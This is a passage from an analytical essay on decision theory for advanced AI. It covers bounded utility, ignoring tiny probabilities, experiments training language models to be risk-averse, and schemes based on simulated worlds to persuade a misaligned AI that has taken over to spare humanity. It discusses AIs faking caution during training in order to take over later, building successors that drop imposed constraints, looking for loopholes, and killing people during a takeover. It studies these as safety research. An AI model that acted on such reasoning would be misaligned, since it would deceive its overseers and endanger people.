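For these agents, the second factor may also be infinite. This happens if the probability of a terrible background falls too slowly as the background gets worse. The agent then gives every option an expected utility of minus infinity. The agent can't use its formula to answer Wilkinson's Indus Valley objection, because that objection relies on a very wide spread of possible backgrounds.

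### Better for no one and worse for Alice

Kosonen raises another problem for bounded utility, for an agent that measures how good an outcome is by adding up everyone's wellbeing. If the total could be arbitrarily large, the agent needs a curved function to turn it into bounded utility. The curve leads the agent to violate Ex Ante Pareto, the principle that one option is better overall than another if it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone.

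In Kosonen's example, which affects only Alice, she can have a safe level of wellbeing or an even chance of a somewhat higher or lower one, with a slightly better average. With larger numbers, suppose she can have 100 units of wellbeing for sure or an even chance of 250 or nothing. The gamble averages 125, so it is better for her if the best option is the one that gives her the most wellbeing on average. But an agent that valued total wellbeing w at 1 − e^(−0.01w) would value the sure 100 at 0.63 and the gamble at 0.46. It would choose the safe option, even though that is worse for Alice and no better for anyone else.

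Kosonen argues that the conflict remains even if, as a critic might say, Alice and everyone else should be cautious too. Suppose a thousand people each value their own wellbeing by the formula the agent applies to total wellbeing. Everyone can either get 37 units for sure or share a single coin flip that gives them all 100 units or nothing. Each person values the flip at about 38 units, so it is better for everyone. But the agent chooses the sure total of 37,000 over an even chance of 100,000 or nothing. If each person had a separate coin, the agent would choose the flips.

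Like Kowalczyk's argument about the two islands, this might persuade an AI that cared about each person for their own sake to give up its ceiling, but it wouldn't persuade a paperclip maximizer. However, Kosonen doesn't think Ex Ante Pareto favours ignoring small probabilities over bounding utility, because ignoring them also violates the principle.

Forethought's proposal avoids the worst of this because it would make AIs cautious about their own resources, not about humanity's total wellbeing. Forethought also advises developers not to combine this caution with an unconstrained goal of maximizing welfare.

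### Staying bounded and becoming bounded

If an agent's utility is already bounded above and below, the argument for goal preservation supports keeping it that way. Suppose the agent has $1,000, which gives it a utility of 0.99995, and is considering building a linear successor that would stake everything on a one-in-a-million chance of the universe. The agent values that gamble at about 0.000001, so it won't build the successor. De Blanc's theorem doesn't undermine this calculation, because expected utilities always converge when utility is bounded. Everitt and colleagues' theorem about realistic agents also assumes bounded utility, so it applies better to this agent than to a fanatic.

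If an agent has a ceiling but no floor, its expected utilities diverge under Solomonoff's prior when possible losses are unlimited, so it can't rank keeping its goals above rewriting them. Even with a prior that avoided this, it would be reluctant to add the floor it seems to need. It would pay $5,395 to avoid the stranger's $10,000 threat, while a successor with a floor at zero debt would pay almost nothing, which the agent would see as reckless. The agent might still add a floor if potential blackmailers could read its code and would leave it alone once it had one.

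None of this gives an unbounded agent a reason to become bounded, even though bounded preferences can be reflectively stable for an agent that already has them. A linear agent values a 51 percent chance of $394 at about $201 and a 50 percent chance of the universe at half the universe. It would therefore expect to lose nearly half the universe by building a successor that preferred the chance at $394.

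Uncertainty about values could also upset a bounded agent's stability. Dai argued that an AI with any philosophical competence would be unsure which moral theory was right, which conflicts with training it to hold particular values. Even a 1 percent credence in linear values can make an AI fanatical if it weights each theory's values by its credence and adds them up. Thornley suggested constraining the AI to act risk-aversely while leaving its beliefs about ethics open, much as human philosophers rarely act on every theory they find convincing. That might keep the AI's behaviour moderate, but if it came to believe that value was linear, it might regard the constraint as an obstacle and leave it out of its successor.

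### Training at low stakes, testing at high ones

A linear agent won't bound its own utility, so developers would have to make it cautious before it could resist. The caution it learned from small gambles would also have to carry over to enormous ones.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with a benchmark called RiskAverseOOD. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then asked it to choose between a "Cooperate" option with a good chance of a moderate payoff and a "Rebel" option with a lower chance of a vastly larger one. The test prizes included sums like 2.6 × 10⁷⁷ dollars, which the model was to treat as representing correspondingly vast resources.

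The researchers compared several methods. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model on worked answers that followed the formula, and tie training added questions in which two or more options were equally good. Direct preference optimization used pairs of answers, one risk-averse and one that maximized expected value. Activation steering changed the model's internal activity while it answered.

| Method | Chose "Cooperate" at astronomical stakes |
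|---|---|
| No training | 2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | about 70% |
| Tie training | about 70% |
| Direct preference optimization | 52% |
| Activation steering | 39% |

The learned caution carried over at least partly across 98 orders of magnitude, and Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in two other sizes of Qwen3 and in a Gemma and a Llama model. A separate model they trained to score answers scored risk-averse reasoning above the alternatives 99.6 percent of the time, although recognizing a good answer is easier than producing one. They concluded that the caution was not yet consistent enough to be a reliable failsafe. A model with an independent 70 percent chance of cooperating on each occasion would have less than a 3 percent chance of cooperating ten times in a row.

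A model might also learn the format of the questions and little else. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* tested this on four newer Qwen and Gemma models by changing how the choices appeared, for instance embedding them in a larger task or replacing numerical probabilities with words like "likely". On both Qwen models, the best version trained on a written description of a cautious character chose correctly 90 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 percent for models trained with Zhang and colleagues' methods. On the Gemma models, the older methods did as well or better. When the researchers removed the menu of options and let the models divide a budget freely, models trained with the older methods often put all of it into the gamble. The larger Gemma model with the cautious character was too cautious and refused favourable bets in every test close to the point of indifference.

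Current frontier models are somewhat cautious without this training, but far less than the formula requires. Mikaelson and colleagues found that Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 gave up about 5 percent of a gamble's expected value for certainty when that value was $10, and about 15 percent when it was $10 million. The formula implies almost exactly the same discount as the models' at $10, for a coin flip that pays $20 or nothing. But an agent that followed the formula would accept $70 in cash in place of a coin flip that pays $20 million or nothing.

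All these experiments measure what models choose in hypothetical gambles. An AI that already had linear preferences and understood its training could give the cautious answers while waiting for a real chance to take over. Forethought hopes that developers can instil risk aversion before an AI has the long-term goals and the understanding of its situation that it would need to fake caution. It cites an experiment in which training GPT-4o on a single pass through 32 examples made it choose cautiously between gambles and describe itself as risk-averse.

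## A successor that ignores tiny probabilities

Training an AI to be cautious changes how much it values large prizes. Developers could instead leave its values alone and have it ignore very unlikely outcomes. Nicolaus Bernoulli, the mathematician who devised the St. Petersburg lottery, suggested in 1714 that people should count cases with a very small probability as nothing, even if they "can give a very great expectation". Philosophers call this probability discounting, or Nicolausian discounting.

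The naturalist Buffon put the threshold at 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, because reasonable people ignored that risk. The mathematician Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between the daily risks of death at 47 and at 37, which he thought worried nobody.

Bradley Monton's *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) revived the idea. Monton argues that people should discount very small probabilities to zero, however large the utilities, because expected-utility maximizers can needlessly face a high probability of ending up "poor and on death's door". His own threshold is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, but he lets others choose a different one within reason. Nicholas Smith had argued in 2014 that discounting is permissible but not required. Smith wanted a sensible value for the Pasadena game, and his threshold might not affect lotteries with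 finitely many outcomes.

### A threshold of one in a billion

Suppose a paperclip maximizer builds a successor that ignores every outcome with a probability below 10⁻⁹. The successor scales up the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, then picks the option with the most expected paperclips. It gives the stranger's promise a credence of 10⁻²⁰, so it pays him nothing, whatever he offers. It ignores his threats too, unlike Forethought's agent.

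The successor would value a St. Petersburg ticket at about $29, because it counts only the first 29 prizes and each adds a dollar of expected value. So the genie can't get it to swap every possible prize for a new ticket.

But its utility is still linear, so it would choose a 50% chance of getting the universe over a slightly better chance of getting $394. It would also give up 100 paperclips for a one-in-a-billion chance of 10¹⁵ paperclips, because that chance is exactly at the threshold. Kosonen doubts that any threshold could rule out all the objectionable gambles without also ruling out acceptable ones.

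A trader could exploit the threshold. Suppose the successor owns a ticket that has a one-in-a-billion chance of winning 10¹⁵ paperclips if the drawing machine works, and there is a 1 percent chance that the machine is broken. The overall chance of winning is 0.99 × 10⁻⁹, which is below the threshold, so the successor sells the ticket for one paperclip. The trader then tests the machine. If it works, the ticket is now worth a million paperclips to the successor, which buys it back for 900,000. The trader has a 99 percent chance of making this profit and can repeat the trick with another ticket.

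An agent that foresaw these trades would keep the ticket. But even with foresight, it would pay a fixed sum to raise its chance of a large prize from just below the threshold to the threshold, however small the increase. Kosonen doesn't find this especially worrying, since the agent at least gets a slightly better chance for its money.

### A hundred million possible fires

Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a fire will destroy the successor's factory this year, which would mean a trillion fewer paperclips. Installing sprinklers would mean a million fewer. The successor could classify possible fires by which of 10,000 machines starts the fire and which of 10,000 equal parts of the year it starts in. That makes a hundred million equally likely fires, each with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰. Under the naive rule, the successor ignores every one of them, so it acts as if there were no risk of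 fire and doesn't install the sprinklers. If it described the fire as a single event, it would install them.

A commenter on the forum post *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* raises the same problem with an example in which an unhealthy diet adds a one-in-a-million chance of each of a million diseases. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, counts this dependence on how an agent describes the world among the drawbacks of ignoring improbable states. Another is that the agent becomes indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one.

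Kosonen considers treating outcomes as the same if the agent has no preference between them. All fires that destroy the same number of paperclips would then count as one outcome. This works if every fire destroys exactly a trillion paperclips. But if the number destroyed depends on where and when the fire starts, a paperclip maximizer cares about the differences, and each fire may again be too unlikely to count. The agent could lower its threshold in such cases, but even a lower threshold fails for a dart that yields a different amount at every point on the board, because each point has a probability of zero.

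### Kosonen's repairs

The naive rule also violates dominance, because it treats a tiny chance of a million dollars as no better than no chance. The simplest repair is to use the ignored outcomes to break ties, but Kosonen shows that this isn't enough. Her example uses a threshold of 3 percent to keep the numbers readable.

| | State 1 (49%) | State 2 (1%) | State 3 (1%) | State 4 (49%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
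| Option A | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 |
| Option B | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

Option B is better in state 2 and the same everywhere else. The total chance of $100 is below 3 percent under either option, so the agent ignores that prize. It then values A at $5.05 and B at $5.00, because A has a slightly higher chance of $10. There is no tie to break, so it chooses A.

The agent could ignore unlikely states of the world instead of unlikely prizes. It would then drop states 2 and 3 for both options, find a tie, and use the ignored states to break it in favor of B. But if it merges states that don't matter to a particular comparison, its preferences can form a cycle. In another of Kosonen's examples, a machine picks a number from 1 to 100 and the agent ignores states with a probability below 2 percent.

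| | Number 1 | Number 2 | Numbers 3 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| Option B | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Option C | $1,000 | $1 | $1 |

When the agent compares A with B, numbers 1 and 2 form a single state with a probability of 2 percent, so it counts them and prefers A. When it compares B with C, it ignores number 1 and prefers B. When it compares C with A, numbers 1 and 2 are separate states, so it ignores both and prefers C. A trader could charge it a fee to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A again. Comparing all three options at once avoids this cycle, but then adding C to a choice between A and B makes the agent switch from A to B.

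Kosonen finds tail discounting a more plausible repair. It orders an option's outcomes from worst to best and removes a small slice of probability from each end. If each slice is one in a billion, the successor can't overlook the fires, because together they make up 1 percent of the probability. Kosonen shows that tail discounting also avoids these violations of dominance. It would give every option a finite value under Solomonoff's prior, because the remaining outcomes lie between two finite amounts.

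Pruss (2022) proposes limiting extreme values instead of discarding them. Any value above an upper limit counts as that limit, and any value below a lower limit counts as the lower limit. The limits depend on how likely the extreme outcomes are, so they vary with the agent's prospects.

### Cibinel's dilemma

A successor that uses tail discounting can still end up paying the stranger. Suppose it already has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making 10³⁰ paperclips, perhaps by settling distant galaxies, and the stranger offers to raise that chance by 10⁻²⁰. Because the successor already has that chance, a prize of 10³⁰ falls outside the top billionth of its outcomes, and the increase counts in full. It would pay him up to ten billion paperclips, as a fanatic would. It would ignore him only if he promised something far better than anything it already had a reasonable chance of getting.

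It could avoid this by comparing each option with doing nothing and ignoring the most unlikely gains and losses. It would then refuse the stranger even if it had high hopes. But Kosonen notes that such rules must sometimes violate stochastic dominance.

Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that the difficulty is general. In some lotteries every outcome is improbable, yet intuitively none should be ignored, so the agent needs a procedure for deciding which improbable outcomes count. Cibinel argues that any such procedure leads either to fanatical choices as bad as those of expected-value maximization or to circular preferences, even if the threshold varies with the context.

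### Risks that add up

A superintelligence might also make the same small mistake billions of times. Suppose each cycle of a machine has a 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ chance of destroying the factory, and a safety check uses up one paperclip. If the successor considers each cycle separately, it never runs the check. After a billion cycles, there is a 39 percent chance that the factory has been destroyed.

The commenter on *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* turns this into a way of making money. In his "Inverse Lottery", 10,000 people each receive a dollar, except for one randomly chosen "winner" who must pay $20,000. Suppose someone offers a larger version to two billion copies of the successor. Each gets one paperclip, except for a random copy that must hand over ten billion. A fanatic would decline, but each copy ignores its one-in-two-billion chance of losing and accepts. Together they lose about eight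 billion paperclips for certain. If they all want to maximize the total, accepting is a mistake by their own standards.

Defenders of discounting reply that an agent should add up similar risks before applying the threshold. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* argues that a person can sensibly adopt a policy of always wearing a seatbelt because, although a single drive may be very unlikely to kill anyone, the lifetime chance of dying in a car crash is about 1 in 100. Smith and Monton also think people should evaluate relevantly similar choices together. This would save the factory and protect the copies, provided the agent knows which choices to group.

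Other agents' choices can matter too. In one of Kosonen's cases, many asteroid defence systems each have a tiny chance of saving the Earth, but enough of them together would almost certainly succeed. If the operators ignore their individual chances, nobody launches. If they count the combined chance instead, whether an operator should launch depends on how many other systems there are, even distant ones the operator can't affect.

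*Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* suggests basing the threshold on how often an agent could take a similar deal in its lifetime. The agent can ignore the deal if it would expect less than one payoff from taking every such deal. Someone who accepted a deal with a 10⁻²¹ chance of success every second for 60 years would almost certainly never win. But the threshold falls as the agent's lifetime grows, and a superintelligence that expected more than 10²⁰ similar offers would have to take the stranger seriously. The proposal would also allow people to skip seatbelts if they expected less than one serious crash in a lifetime. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* acknowledges this and suggests a stricter cutoff for cautious agents.

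An agent that ignores probabilities below a threshold can also end up taking a long shot in stages. Suppose it can stake one paperclip on a one-in-a-million chance of ten million. If it wins, it can stake everything on a one-in-a-million chance of ten million times as much, and so on for five rounds. Each round multiplies its expected paperclips by ten, and no round has odds below one in a billion. If the agent judges each round separately, it will play them all, although its chance of winning all five is only 10⁻³⁰. Kosonen calls a similar sequence "Discounter's Ruin".

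### Paying to avoid its own choice

Looking ahead would protect the successor from this sequence, but in Kosonen's most serious money pump, looking ahead is what makes the agent pay.

Suppose the successor uses tail discounting and holds a ticket that pays 10¹² paperclips if an event with probability 2 × 10⁻⁹ happens. If it happens, a trader will offer to swap the prize for a 40 percent chance of 10¹³ paperclips. The successor knows that it would accept, because the swap quadruples the expected number of paperclips. But for now, the chance of winning the larger prize is only 0.8 × 10⁻⁹, so the successor ignores it. The trader offers to cancel the swap for 500 paperclips.

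| Plan | If the event happens | Otherwise | Value beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the ticket, refuse the swap | 10¹² | 0 | about 1,000 |
| Pay to cancel the swap | 10¹² − 500 | −500 | about 500 |
| Keep the ticket, accept the swap | 40% chance of 10¹³ | 0 | 0 |

The successor expects to accept the swap if it gets the chance, so it pays the 500. It could have had the same ticket for free by refusing both offers. The linear agent wouldn't pay, because it values the last plan most, at 8,000 paperclips.

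An agent could avoid this by considering only its immediate options and ignoring what it will do later, but Kosonen shows that a trader could then exploit it with a reversed version of the scheme. The defenders' better reply is that the agent should plan ahead and stick to the plan. An AI that can rewrite its own code could commit to refusing the swap without losing anything, and it would end up with the best plan in the table.

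Kosonen objects that planning ahead leads to terrible choices in other cases. Suppose the successor will receive one paperclip unless an event with a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁹ happens. If the event happens, the successor can either receive nothing or take a gamble with a 49 percent chance of losing everything it has ever made and a 51 percent chance of gaining one paperclip. Once the event had happened, it would refuse the gamble. But when it plans ahead, the probability of losing everything is only 0.98 × 10⁻⁹, so it ignores that possibility and considers only the slightly better chance of a paperclip. It therefore commits to the gamble, and would do so however bad the loss was.

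Kosonen considers this untenable even if nobody is trying to exploit the agent. She acknowledges that a defender might accuse her of begging the question, since the disaster is exactly the kind of outcome that an agent following the rule would ignore. The commitment is an improvement by the successor's own standards. An agent that applies the threshold afresh at every choice would therefore rewrite itself to carry out a plan made in advance, so the rule is not reflectively stable.

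That agent would be harder to exploit, but it might respond badly to surprises. When making its plan, the successor might put the chance of the stranger tearing open the sky below one in a billion. If the stranger then did it, the successor might still ignore any enormous prize or disaster that followed, because it would have committed to the plan before seeing the new evidence.

### Could a former fanatic settle here?

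Christiano considered ignoring small probabilities much less appealing than bounding utility, because it violates dominance even when a lottery has only finitely many parts. The successor prefers a 40 percent chance of 10¹³ paperclips to a sure 10¹², and it prefers one paperclip to none. But if the trader improves both parts of the ticket in these two ways, the successor's valuation of it falls from about 1,000 paperclips to about one, because the successor now ignores the chance of the large prize. A linear agent violates dominance only in lotteries with infinitely many parts, and an agent whose utility has a ceiling and a floor doesn't violate it at all.

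An agent that gave up fanaticism because it violated dominance therefore can't consistently adopt this rule. Avoiding exploitation would also be an odd reason to adopt it. The fanatic can already escape the genie by committing to keep its first ticket, and the successor needs the same kind of commitment to escape the trader. The trader's scheme is easier to run than the genie's because it doesn't require unlimited wealth.

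Discounting makes more sense for an agent whose main complaint is that its expected values diverge, since tail discounting fixes that. It also partly suits an agent that dislikes almost certainly ending up with nothing, although the successor would still stake everything on a two-in-a-billion chance of a large enough prize.

Monton replies that expected utility theory can violate dominance too, for instance by treating a prize for hitting one exact point on a dartboard as worth nothing, so he doesn't think such violations are a special problem for discounting. He also suggests adding dominance as a rule, so that an agent could first reject dominated options and then apply its threshold to the rest. Kosonen finds this ad hoc.

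If Smith is right that ignoring tiny probabilities is permissible, an AI that already does so need not be irrational. But that gives an AI whose utility is linear in paperclips no reason to start, because it would still count ignoring long shots as a loss of expected paperclips.

Rethink Priorities' *an epistemic defense of rounding down* argues from evidence, not values, that an agent can sometimes have good reason to round very small probabilities down to zero, because evidence is usually too coarse to give very improbable outcomes a definite probability. A superintelligence with better evidence would need to round less often. Even where its evidence was coarse, a linear agent might not round. If it thought the stranger's chance of delivering 10³⁰ paperclips was equally likely to be zero or 10⁻²⁰, it would average the two and still give up to five billion paperclips in exchange.

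## An offer of ten planets for sparing humanity

The stranger with 10³⁰ paperclips to give away is a thought experiment, but some people want to make a similar offer to a real future AI. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi (2024) imagines an AI that has escaped its makers' control and taken over the world. He hopes to persuade it to spare humanity by arguing that it might be in a simulation whose owners reward AIs for doing so.

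Suppose people like us, with better luck, solve alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend, and go on to settle much of the universe. Matolcsi wants them to use a small part of their resources to simulate societies that are about to build superintelligence. If computers can't make the simulations convincing enough, the civilization could use real planets under a fake night sky. When an AI takes over one of these societies and spares its humans, the civilization gives it ten planets in the real universe, to use as it likes as long as it doesn't torture anyone. An AI that harms the humans gets, at best, a server to run on.

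An AI that takes over the real Earth can't tell whether it is in one of these simulations, so it has a reason to spare real people. Versions of the idea go back at least to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson. Matolcsi regards his version as a form of acausal trade, in which people in worlds where alignment succeeded give up resources to save people in worlds where it failed.

### One planet against ten

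Let q be the AI's probability of being in such a simulation, and suppose that it is otherwise in base reality. Sparing the humans gains it ten planets in the simulation and costs it one in base reality, where it gets the rest of the universe either way. An AI whose utility is linear in planets therefore spares them if

10q − (1 − q) > 0,

which means that q must be more than 1/11, or about 9 percent. If q is 20 percent, sparing is worth 1.2 planets on average.

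The number of simulations matters less than the total number of planets given away in them. Suppose humans succeed in one world in 1,000. If each successful civilization runs 100 simulations and gives the AI ten planets in each, it gives away 1,000 planets, just enough to make up for the 999 worlds in which an AI gives up one planet. A single simulation with a prize of 1,000 planets would work equally well, because the AI would be much less likely to be in it but the prize would be proportionally larger.

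Matolcsi accepts this for an expected-utility maximizer, but he isn't convinced that the first AI to take over will be one. He still prefers many simulations with small prizes, because another kind of AI might care more about how likely it is to be in a simulation.

### Seventy-five coin flips

Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that the worlds where humanity survives would have enough resources to make this offer. On the many-worlds view of quantum mechanics, chance events split the world into branches, and humanity might survive in the branches where these events went well. But someone who gives humanity a 20 percent chance of surviving need not think that it survives in 20 percent of branches. It may survive in nearly all of them or almost none, and the person doesn't know which.

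If survival depended on 75 even-odds events all going the right way, the surviving branches would have 2⁻⁷⁵, or about 2.6 × 10⁻²³, of the total weight. They would have to offer an AI about 3.8 × 10²² stars, roughly all they could own, for every star they wanted it to give up. Soares chose 75 to mark the point where the survivors can no longer trade for even one star, not as an estimate of the real number, although he guessed that branches containing the same people as ours would be rarer still.

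Matolcsi replies that the survivors don't have to be the same people. They could be a civilization that split from ours 200 years ago, as long as it was similar enough to think of the same proposal. Soares answers that such distantly related civilizations would have many other lost worlds to care about. Matolcsi thinks only the ratio of saved worlds to lost ones matters, since there would also be more of these civilizations.

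In the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt also argued that a figure like 2⁻⁷⁵ fits badly with Soares's choice of career. Suppose Soares's existence lowers the risk of a takeover by one in ten billion. A tiny quantum event could easily have changed his conception, so a few such events can change humanity's chances by far more than 2⁻⁷⁵. Soares agreed that 75 well-chosen quantum flips fifty years ago could very likely have saved a doomed world by changing who was born, but guessed that 75 flips today could not. Greenblatt conceded that the trade would be difficult even if one branch in ten billion survived.

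Soares also objected that the survivors can't know exactly which AIs took over in other branches, so he expected them to waste nearly all their planets on AIs that never existed. Matolcsi answered that they don't need an exact match. If they simulate a fair sample of the AIs that people might build, paperclip maximizers will make up about the same share of the AIs that receive planets as of the AIs that give one up. A paperclip maximizer can therefore expect the trade to produce more paperclips overall. Matolcsi proposed a bet on the point, and Soares conceded it while they were settling the terms. Soares still thinks that aliens are more likely buyers than surviving humans, and that they might want us for strange purposes.

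A young AI also might not know how hard alignment was, which it needs to know to calculate the odds. If it sees a 20 percent chance that humans succeed at alignment nearly everywhere and then run these simulations, q is already well above 1/11. Further research might convince it that humans almost never succeed. Matolcsi suggests that the simulators could tamper with a simulated AI's reasoning to make it reach this conclusion wrongly, so that no AI could fully trust that conclusion. He isn't sure this would be ethical.

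### Simulations run by the winner

Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter, points out that an AI that wins can run simulations too. Suppose again that humans succeed in one world in 1,000, and that each successful civilization runs a million simulations, for an average of 1,000 per world. If every victorious AI runs 99,000 low-compute simulations of its own youth, a young AI should think it has only a 1 percent chance of being in one of the humans' simulations. This is far below 1/11, which might seem to favor taking the planet.

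But the 1/11 figure applies only if the sole alternative is base reality. In the victorious AIs' simulations, the young AI gains nothing whether it spares the simulated humans or kills them. It should therefore ignore those simulations and compare its 1 percent chance of gaining ten planets with its chance of losing a real one, which is now only about one in 100,000. Sparing humanity still has a much higher expected value.

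To change the result, the victorious AI would have to reward its simulated copies more for killing humans than the humans reward them for sparing them. In this example, it would have to give up about 10,000 planets to do so. Matolcsi likewise says that an AI with linear utility couldn't outbid humanity. Some people would gladly give up many planets to save Earth, but the AI has no reason to give up more than one planet to keep one.

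The trick might work on an AI that mainly wants to survive. Matolcsi hopes to get more from such an AI by asking it to hand power to a successor that shares humanity's values but promises to protect the original AI. In his simulations, an AI that does this is certain to survive, one that merely spares the humans has a 50 percent chance, and one that harms them has at most a 25 percent chance. If q is 20 percent and the AI would always survive in base reality, its overall chance of survival is at most 85 percent if it harms the humans, 90 percent if it spares them, and 100 percent if it hands over power and the successor keeps its promise.

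The AI could instead conquer the universe, simulate its own youth many times and let every copy live. Keeping a copy alive takes far fewer resources than ten planets, so the AI could run enough copies that its younger self would almost certainly survive whatever it did. Matolcsi says he doesn't know how to reason about this strategy. He still expects the AI to spare humanity, because doing so takes few resources and improves its chances if it is in a simulation run by humans.

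Bushnaq doubts that simulations can get around ordinary bargaining. He thinks that if humanity had a small chance p of winning the universe, it can expect to keep a share roughly proportional to p, which might give people one more year instead of a billion. Greenblatt guesses that a hundred-millionth of the expected resources would be enough to stop the AI from killing everyone.

### The cost of waiting a year

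The AI might give up more than a planet by sparing humanity. The fastest way to start settling the universe might be to turn the whole Earth into a factory for space probes, which would make it uninhabitable. Matolcsi cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts about three galaxies permanently out of reach. That is one part in five billion of the reachable universe. If aliens are expanding towards us, Matolcsi thinks a year's delay could lose the AI up to one part in 100 million.

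Ten planets would not compensate the AI for three galaxies. To keep the AI's threshold at 1/11, the simulators would have to offer thirty galaxies, which is still a tiny fraction of what they would own.

According to Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), the delay would probably be less than a month, and keeping people physically alive would take well under a billionth of the AI's eventual resources. Keeping them only as computer emulations might take a trillionth. These figures are for a patient AI. Even a short delay might matter a lot to an AI that cared much more about this month than the next, or that was racing against other AIs.

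Sparing humanity would take so few of an AI's resources that a very weak motive could be enough. A promise from possible simulators is one such motive, but the AI might also care slightly about people, or expect to meet aliens who do. Redwood Research gives a 70 percent chance that some small motive of this kind exists and is enough to stop the AI from killing people as it expands its industry. A reader replied that trade with surviving human branches deserved about 1 percent, for much the same reasons as Soares.

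### Two rival offers

Matolcsi acknowledges that the AI might consider many other possible simulators with different wishes. He thinks this probably doesn't matter, because he doubts that many of them are about as probable as a successful humanity. But a fanatical AI would take even a rival that was a trillion times less probable seriously if it offered enough.

Suppose three AIs each think there is a 20 percent chance that they are in Matolcsi's simulation. They also assign a probability of 10⁻¹² to being simulated by a group in a far larger universe that wants a ruthless ally and will give 10²⁰ planets to an AI that kills the humans. Then they think of a third group, with a probability of 10⁻¹⁵, that will give 10³⁰ planets to an AI that spares the humans.

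The first AI is a fanatic with linear utility. Matolcsi's offer makes sparing humanity better by 1.2 planets in expectation. The second group's offer is worth 10⁻¹² × 10²⁰ = 100 million planets, so the AI decides to kill everyone. The third group's offer is worth 10¹⁵ planets, so it decides to spare them after all. If it then imagined a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of 10⁴⁰ planets for killing them, it would switch back. Under a prior like Solomonoff's, where its expected values diverge, these reversals might never stop, and humanity's survival could depend on how many hypotheses the AI had time to consider.

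The human simulators could raise their own offer to a little over 500 million planets, which would beat the offer of 100 million. But to beat the last offer, they would need to promise more than 5 × 10²² planets, which is more than one for every star in Soares's calculation.

The second AI has bounded utility. If it controls x planets, its utility is x / (x + 1000). Suppose it will control 10²⁰ planets if it is in base reality. Giving up one of them lowers its utility by about 10⁻³⁷, while getting ten planets instead of none raises it by 0.0099. It therefore accepts Matolcsi's offer if q is more than about 10⁻³⁵. Even the 2.6 × 10⁻²³ chance that Soares used to rule out the trade would be enough.

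The ceiling also keeps either rival offer from being worth more than its probability. At a q of 20 percent, Matolcsi's offer is worth about 0.002 to this AI and the offer for killing the humans is worth 10⁻¹², so the AI spares them. But if q were only 2.6 × 10⁻²³, the offer for killing them would be worth trillions of times more than Matolcsi's, and the AI would take it. It would compare the remaining long shots almost entirely by their probability rather than their size.

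The third AI has linear utility but ignores probabilities below one in a billion. It therefore ignores both rivals, and at 20 percent it spares the humans for an expected gain of 1.2 planets. If q were 2.6 × 10⁻²³, it would ignore Matolcsi's offer too, however large the prize. If each surviving civilization ran about 40 trillion simulations, q would rise above one in a billion and the AI would consider the offer, though the survivors would still have to offer enough planets in total. Matolcsi's preference for many small prizes therefore makes sense for this AI, but it makes no difference to the fanatic.

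| What the AI considers | Fanatical | Bounded | Ignores tiny chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matolcsi's offer at 20% | spares | spares | spares |
| The same, plus the offer for killing | kills | spares | spares |
| The same, plus both rival offers | spares | spares | spares |
| Matolcsi's offer at 2.6 × 10⁻²³ | kills | spares | kills |
| The same, plus both rival offers | spares | kills | kills |

How readily the bounded AI spares humanity depends on which planets it counts. If it cares about every planet that any AI has filled with paperclips, and believes that 10²⁰ of them already exist outside the simulation, ten more are worth almost nothing to it. Losing one planet and gaining ten then both matter less by about the same factor, so its threshold for sparing humanity rises back to 1/11. This is the same problem as the paperclips buried in Egypt, and in this case it could determine whether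 people survive.

*A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) proposes a related scheme called *simulation theology*. It would give AIs the belief that they are in a simulation that exists for humanity's development, and that its owner could end it if they harm humanity. An AI can't observe how much harm the owner will tolerate, and it has a great deal to lose, so even moderate credence in this belief might make caution the only rational choice. That could well be true of an AI with bounded utility, but a fanatical one might still risk its simulated world for a tiny chance of something far larger.

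### Deaths during the takeover

None of these offers gives the fanatic much reason to avoid killing people while it is still seizing power. Matolcsi would reduce the reward in proportion to the number of deaths, but he expects an AI to accept the reduction if violence makes it more likely to win. Suppose winning in base reality is worth 10²⁰ planets and q is 20 percent. The full ten-planet reward is then worth two planets in expectation. A linear AI would give up the reward for any increase of more than 2.5 × 10⁻²⁰ in its chance of winning.

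The bounded AI would need a much better reason to kill people. It values the payment at 0.002 and the universe at just under 1, so it would give up the payment only if killing people raised its chance of winning by more than about a quarter of a percentage point. Attacking a major military power might raise its chance that much, but destroying a remote island probably wouldn't.

If misaligned AIs take over, Redwood Research expects about half of all people to die and puts the probability of human extinction at about 25 percent. It expects the takeover itself to kill about a quarter of people if industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction.

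### Making the promise early

To receive the ten planets, the AI must change its own code so that it will never harm humans and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years, intervening only to stop them from wiping themselves out. It must make this change before it becomes much smarter and before it tries to find out whether it is in a simulation. Matolcsi lets it take as long as it needs, because making the change reliably would require it to solve a version of the alignment problem for itself.

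Without the change, the AI's good behaviour probably wouldn't last. As it spreads through space, it becomes harder to believe that anyone would simulate so much, so q falls. When q is 20 percent, the linear AI gains an average of 1.2 planets by sparing the humans, but when q is 1 percent, it loses an average of 0.89. An AI that had merely decided to spare them would then reconsider.

Whether the AI would keep a promise written into its code depends on what it changed. If it made the humans' safety one of its final goals, the argument for goal preservation implies that it would keep the promise. If it kept its old goals and only added a rule, it would have a reason to look for loopholes or build a successor without the rule. Matolcsi's simulators would therefore check that the promise covers the AI's successors before rewarding the AI.

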